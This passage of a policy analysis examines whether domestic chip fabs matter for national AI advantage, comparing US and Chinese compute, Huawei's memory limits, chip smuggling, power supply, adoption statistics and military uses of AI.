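Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to gain most from a general-purpose technology when their own country has a strong industrial base in it. Russia used radio jamming against Japan in 1904, ahead of other countries, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did. Drezner, by contrast, has argued that general-purpose technologies reduce military inequality because private companies develop them and sell them widely. Horowitz has suggested that AI could narrow gaps between armed forces for the same reason, though he also warned that the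 cost of compute might exclude all but the richest countries.

This seems to support domestic production, but Ding and Dafoe's measure does not distinguish making a technology from using it. They compare electricity generated per person, and Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A country that generated more power with imported generators would score as well as one that built its own. The closest equivalent for chips would be the number of computers or data centres in a country, not its number of fabs. The industrial base they describe also includes engineers and power networks, which a country can build up while buying much of its equipment abroad.

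In the ITIF interview, Atkinson also objected that a country could have the world's most productive insurance companies and still lose a war because it could not make drones and missiles. Ding agreed that governments should not abandon leading-edge research, especially for military purposes, but said AI might help armed forces most through many ordinary uses, such as better intelligence work in individual units. His reply answers the claim that one superior weapon will decide a war, but not Atkinson's point about production, because a long war uses up weapons quickly, however well an army uses them. A country can build replacement missiles at home with imported chips, as long as the chips keep arriving or it bought enough before the war.

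## AI today: fabs, compute and use

Ding's cases took decades, so historians could see which countries had gained. AI is still spreading, but the steps from a fab to a national advantage are already clear enough to check one at a time. A country's fabs would have to bring it more AI accelerators, and those would have to give it more compute, the computing power for training and running AI models. The compute would have to lead to wider use of AI, and that use would have to make the country richer or stronger than its rivals.

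### The deployment argument

People who doubt that fabs matter much for AI often argue that the gains will go to whoever uses AI most, wherever the chips are made. Their first reason is that fabs take years to build. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, so a fab planned today will probably produce little before 2030. If AI transforms the economy sooner than that, new fabs will start producing too late to affect the outcome.

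If AI changes the economy more slowly, say by adding one to five percentage points to yearly growth, the argument is that markets will determine where chips go. Chips are capital, and their owners will try to put them where they earn the most. Banning sales to a rival country raises the price of chips there, because smugglers and middlemen charge for their work, but chips still get through. Distance hardly matters, since a company can pay to use a model that runs in another country. Companies with the most valuable uses for AI will therefore outbid everyone else for compute, and the growth will appear in the countries where those companies work.

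Supporters compare chips with oil. Oil companies earned a great deal, but the countries that burned oil in their factories and vehicles became the industrial powers. On this view, governments should make it easier for factories, hospitals and offices to adopt AI and worry much less about who makes the chips.

### Replies and concessions

Critics answer that "fast" and "slow" leave out the most likely case, in which AI becomes decisive between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s. In that case, it matters how soon each policy takes effect. A ban on finished accelerators can hold back a rival's models within about two years, and a ban on chipmaking tools within about five. A new fab also takes about five years, and then more time to reach full output. The timing argument is therefore much stronger against fab subsidies than against export controls.

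The reply about compute is stronger. A country that can run ten times as many copies of the same model has ten times as many AI workers. More compute also allows more experiments and larger models. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of two or three years might even grow.

Chips also differ from oil because a buyer can test a barrel of crude but cannot easily confirm that a processor has no hidden flaw. An American bank and a Chinese one will distrust different suppliers, so they will not both buy the cheapest chip. A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, which makes chip embargoes easier to enforce than oil embargoes.

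In a public exchange with critics, one advocate of the deployment argument conceded that the place of manufacture matters more than the argument had allowed, because buyers cannot verify a chip's security. The advocate also accepted that rented compute is harder for Chinese companies to get than the argument had assumed, and that export controls probably affect who has it. The advocate still defended the narrower claim that subsidising fabs at home does little to decide who gains from AI.

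### American AI runs on chips from Taiwan

The United States is the obvious test case for whether a country needs its own fabs. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI could estimate these shares from customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

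Taiwan kept few of the accelerators it made, since the United States and China had 82% and all other countries shared the remaining 18%. This is strong evidence that a country can lead in AI without making accelerators, and that making them is not enough to lead.

The American lead does not prove that the country could do without Taiwan's fabs, because those fabs have never stopped supplying it. Taiwan also has strong reasons to keep its American customers supplied, and a country without such ties might be served last. TSMC has had to turn away Russian customers and many Chinese ones, and China's difficulties suggest that access to leading-edge fabs, at home or abroad, matters a great deal.

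A halt in Taiwanese chip production might hurt China more than the United States overall. Epoch AI traced chips through the goods that each country makes and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply. In AI alone, the United States may have more to lose, because it buys most new accelerators and imports them. According to *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), Taiwan and Mexico account for about half of American trade in AI-related products, and the American goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. The United States got servers for that money, so the deficit is not a loss, but it shows how much the American lead in AI depends on imports.

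Companies in the United States can use compute without owning it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from such firms. Together with xAI, they probably had less than a quarter of the compute in operation at the time. Renting is easy when both companies are in the same country, and the deployment argument assumes that it is nearly as easy across borders.

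### How freely chips move

Export controls have heavily restricted China's access to AI chips, but they have not stopped smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute, but only about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then.

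Trade statistics suggest that the flow continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China's customs recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reported sending to China. China records where a machine was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so the difference went through other countries. Some of it was ordinary servers, which China is allowed to buy. But machines from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers. The paper estimates the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The United States imported processors worth 13 times as much under its tariff exemption in the first half of that year alone.

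China would have bought many more chips in a free market. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed the sale of three million H200s, an older Nvidia accelerator, in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own industry could make until at least 2028. Beijing has also been an obstacle. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It switched capacity to newer chips for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress.

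Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. Nanos and colleagues point out that, as of early December 2026, these companies could legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. This fits the deployment argument well, but such access can end suddenly. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators there that signed up Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Access to models can end just as suddenly. In 2026 an American export control forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from all users within days of its launch, as Goujon and colleagues describe.

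### China's accelerators and their missing memory

China's alternative to importing AI chips is to make its own. Goujon and colleagues estimate how many Ascend accelerators Huawei could make in 2027, based on China's capacity to make 7-nanometre chips. The estimates range from about 1.2 million, if Huawei gets a quarter of that capacity and many of the chips fail, to more than six million, if it gets half of the capacity and 50% of the chips work. Nvidia shipped six million of its much faster Blackwell accelerators in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

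AI processors also need memory. To run a model, a chip first processes the user's request, which mostly takes calculation. It then generates the answer piece by piece, and for each piece it must fetch much of the model from memory again. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters most in this second stage. Samsung and SK hynix have about 85% of the HBM market and Micron has the rest, and American rules bar all three from selling it to China. China's CXMT aimed to start mass production of an older type, HBM3, in 2026.

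Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's output from the memory it can get. Its middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, mainly for reading requests | Slower memory of a kind that Chinese firms make in quantity | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT, mainly for writing answers | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
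| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these Huawei accelerators depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile of that memory should run out in 2026. Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits the gap into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to nine times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times its domestic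 HBM supply through smuggling, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These forecasts rest on guesses about CXMT, which would have to devote 20 times as many wafers to HBM in 2028 as it did at the end of 2025. The gap stays above 20 times even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, so the exact guess matters little. The choice of unit matters more. H100-equivalents measure calculation, but the speed at which a model writes answers depends mostly on how fast chips can read data from memory. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, so the gap in running models would be much smaller than the gap in raw calculation, but still very large.

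### Electricity cannot replace chips

China's advantage is electricity. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it will have enough spare electricity for 280 GW of AI data centres, more than the United States and its main partners combined. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing, so 280 GW of them would do the work of only about 110 GW of Nvidia systems. That would still match American compute in 2030 if China had enough chips to use the electricity.

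China will not have nearly enough AI chips to use that much power. At a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, about 113,000 Ascend chips run on 170 MW, or 1.5 kW each. Six million such chips, the best case for 2027, would need about 9 GW before cooling, or 3% of the supply. Even several years of output at that rate would leave most of the supply unused.

Electricity is too small a share of the cost of AI computing for cheap power to make up for weak chips, though supporters of the deployment argument sometimes claim that a chip a quarter as efficient can compete where electricity costs a quarter as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of the working part of the site at $6.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year over five years. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the highest price in Goujon and colleagues' estimate, a year's electricity for the machines costs about $120 million.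 Free electricity would cut the total by less than a tenth. Power could matter more for the United States, where companies struggle to get new data centres connected to the grid at any price.

### How big the compute gap is

Horinger is also the best-studied example of China's compute gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs and estimate how much heat the machines inside could produce. Three buildings appeared to be running, because the images showed water vapour rising from a cooling tower or coloured blurs from the fans. Cottier and Bye matched the buildings to Huawei's chip sales four months earlier and estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has about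 14 times as much compute.

Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is hard to reconcile with a report, relayed by James (2026) in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Z.ai has switched on only part of the site, and the gigawatt figure is probably the capacity of the buildings.

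The size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked data centres of every kind, building by building. The spending ratio comes from Goujon and colleagues.

| What is counted | United States or its firms | China or its firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, late 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | About 2 |
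| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of the world's | About 10% | About 7 |
| Data-centre spending, 2025 | | | 10 |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 26 |

The second row is the most relevant to AI use because it includes the Nvidia chips that China has bought. It may still overstate the US lead, since a related Epoch AI count of chip owners leaves out smuggled chips. If the 10% does too, and smuggled chips are a third of China's total, the true ratio is nearer five. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their own figures for China's computing clusters as minimums because little about the clusters is public. H100-equivalents are also a rough unit. They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*), and Huawei's less mature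 software probably gets less out of its chips than the peak suggests.

### The same tenfold gap in two markets

How much such a gap matters depends on whether there is enough compute to meet demand. Imagine two countries, A and B, with equally good models. Each has 20 million jobs that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could usefully do. The most valuable million jobs are worth $100,000 a year each, the next million $95,000, and so on down to $5,000 for the last million. A has enough compute for ten million agents and B for one million.

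At first, demand for compute exceeds supply in both countries. Later, compute grows twentyfold in both while the list of jobs stays the same, so even B has enough to fill all 20 million jobs. In the rows marked "slow", A's companies adopt AI for only half the jobs in each group.

| Situation | A's yearly gain | B's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute scarce, both adopt fully | $775 billion | $100 billion |
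| Compute scarce, A slow | $525 billion | $100 billion |
| Compute plentiful, both adopt fully | $1,050 billion | $1,050 billion |
| Compute plentiful, A slow | $525 billion | $1,050 billion |

While compute is scarce, country A stays far ahead even if its companies adopt AI badly. Once compute is plentiful, the tenfold gap in compute gives no advantage, and the country that adopts AI faster gains twice as much as the other.

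Renting helps B less than the deployment argument suggests. If B's companies may rent A's compute during the shortage, they will bid up the rent until the last job filled by an agent is worth the same in both countries. Each country then runs 5.5 million agents at a rent of $75,000 per agent. B has more than five times as many agents as before but pays $337.5 billion for the extra ones, so its gain rises only from $100 billion to $150 billion, while A's rises to $825 billion. In a shortage, much of the gain goes to whoever owns the compute, which may not be the country that made the chips.

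Demand for AI chips still outstrips supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Huawei has put off selling its accelerators abroad because it cannot meet demand in China (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, September 2026). Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, calculates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, a follower with a tenfold gap to close is two and a half years behind, if it can keep up the same growth. Better models will be able to do more jobs, which would prolong the shortage.

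Assuming that both countries have equal models also makes B look better than it should. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to 14 months since 2023, according to Goujon and colleagues. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap was mainly due to compute. He said that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers used to process a given request, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. Chinese companies have partly closed the gap by using more efficient designs and training their models on the answers of American ones.

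### AI Plus and open-weight models

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to work rather than reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Some of China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, do want to reach it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan, which set targets of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues date the second target to 2029 and find both targets vague and hard to measure.

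The policy needs compute because agents that work on long tasks run mostly in large data centres. China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national grid of AI data centres by 2028, with 80% Chinese chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). China's limited chip output could delay the grid, so the shortage of accelerators threatens a policy meant to reduce the effects of that shortage.

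Chinese developers have gone furthest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese models made up 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, compared with 31% for American models. Some of the gains go to foreign users, such as the American company Coinbase, which nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' requests to cheaper Chinese models by default. The developers earn little from this. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. That supports the claim that users gain from AI, but it also leaves Chinese companies with much less money to spend on the next models.

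### What usage figures measure

Published figures on AI use are based on very different measures. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States had used generative AI, which put the United States 24th in its ranking. It estimated about 16% for China, but an official Chinese survey had counted 515 million users by June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own products, which probably miss much of the use of Chinese phone apps. ByteDance's Doubao app had 345 million monthly users in 2026, or about a quarter of China's population, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

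The Emirates' high ranking supports the view that people can use AI widely without a chip industry at home. But the ranking counts everyone who has tried AI equally, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as a programmer whose agents run all day and use thousands of times as much compute. This is probably why the United States can have most of the world's compute and rank only 24th.

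Business surveys may also fail to show how much firms use AI. The European Union's statistics office found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees, and 42% of those in Denmark, used AI in 2025, but a firm that uses it only to translate emails counts as a user. Download counts have a similar problem, since one download may lead to no use or to a service for millions of people.

None of these figures measures whether industries that use the technology become more productive, which is what matters in Ding's theory. In the Japanese case, evidence on this came from growth statistics several years later. Revenue is the closest measure available now, since companies rarely keep paying for something useless, but it leaves out free models and is only weak evidence of the buyers' own gains.

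### AI in the armed forces

There is even less data on military use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chat service with commercial AI models, to its staff, and more than a million people had used it within about two months. That shows quick access to the technology, which would be the easy part under Horowitz's theory. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, but tenders show only what an army wants to buy.

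Two results come closer to measuring AI's military effect. An American army corps used Maven, a system that combines data from many sensors to find targets, in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people did work comparable to that of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are much easier than wars, so the reduction in staff would probably be smaller in a war. In Ukraine, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight reportedly raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software runs on a small onboard processor of a type that many factories can make.

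In cyberattacks, by contrast, having the best model may matter more than using AI widely. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which the United States can see weaknesses in China's networks that China cannot yet see. In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues expected China to have a model with similar abilities within months.
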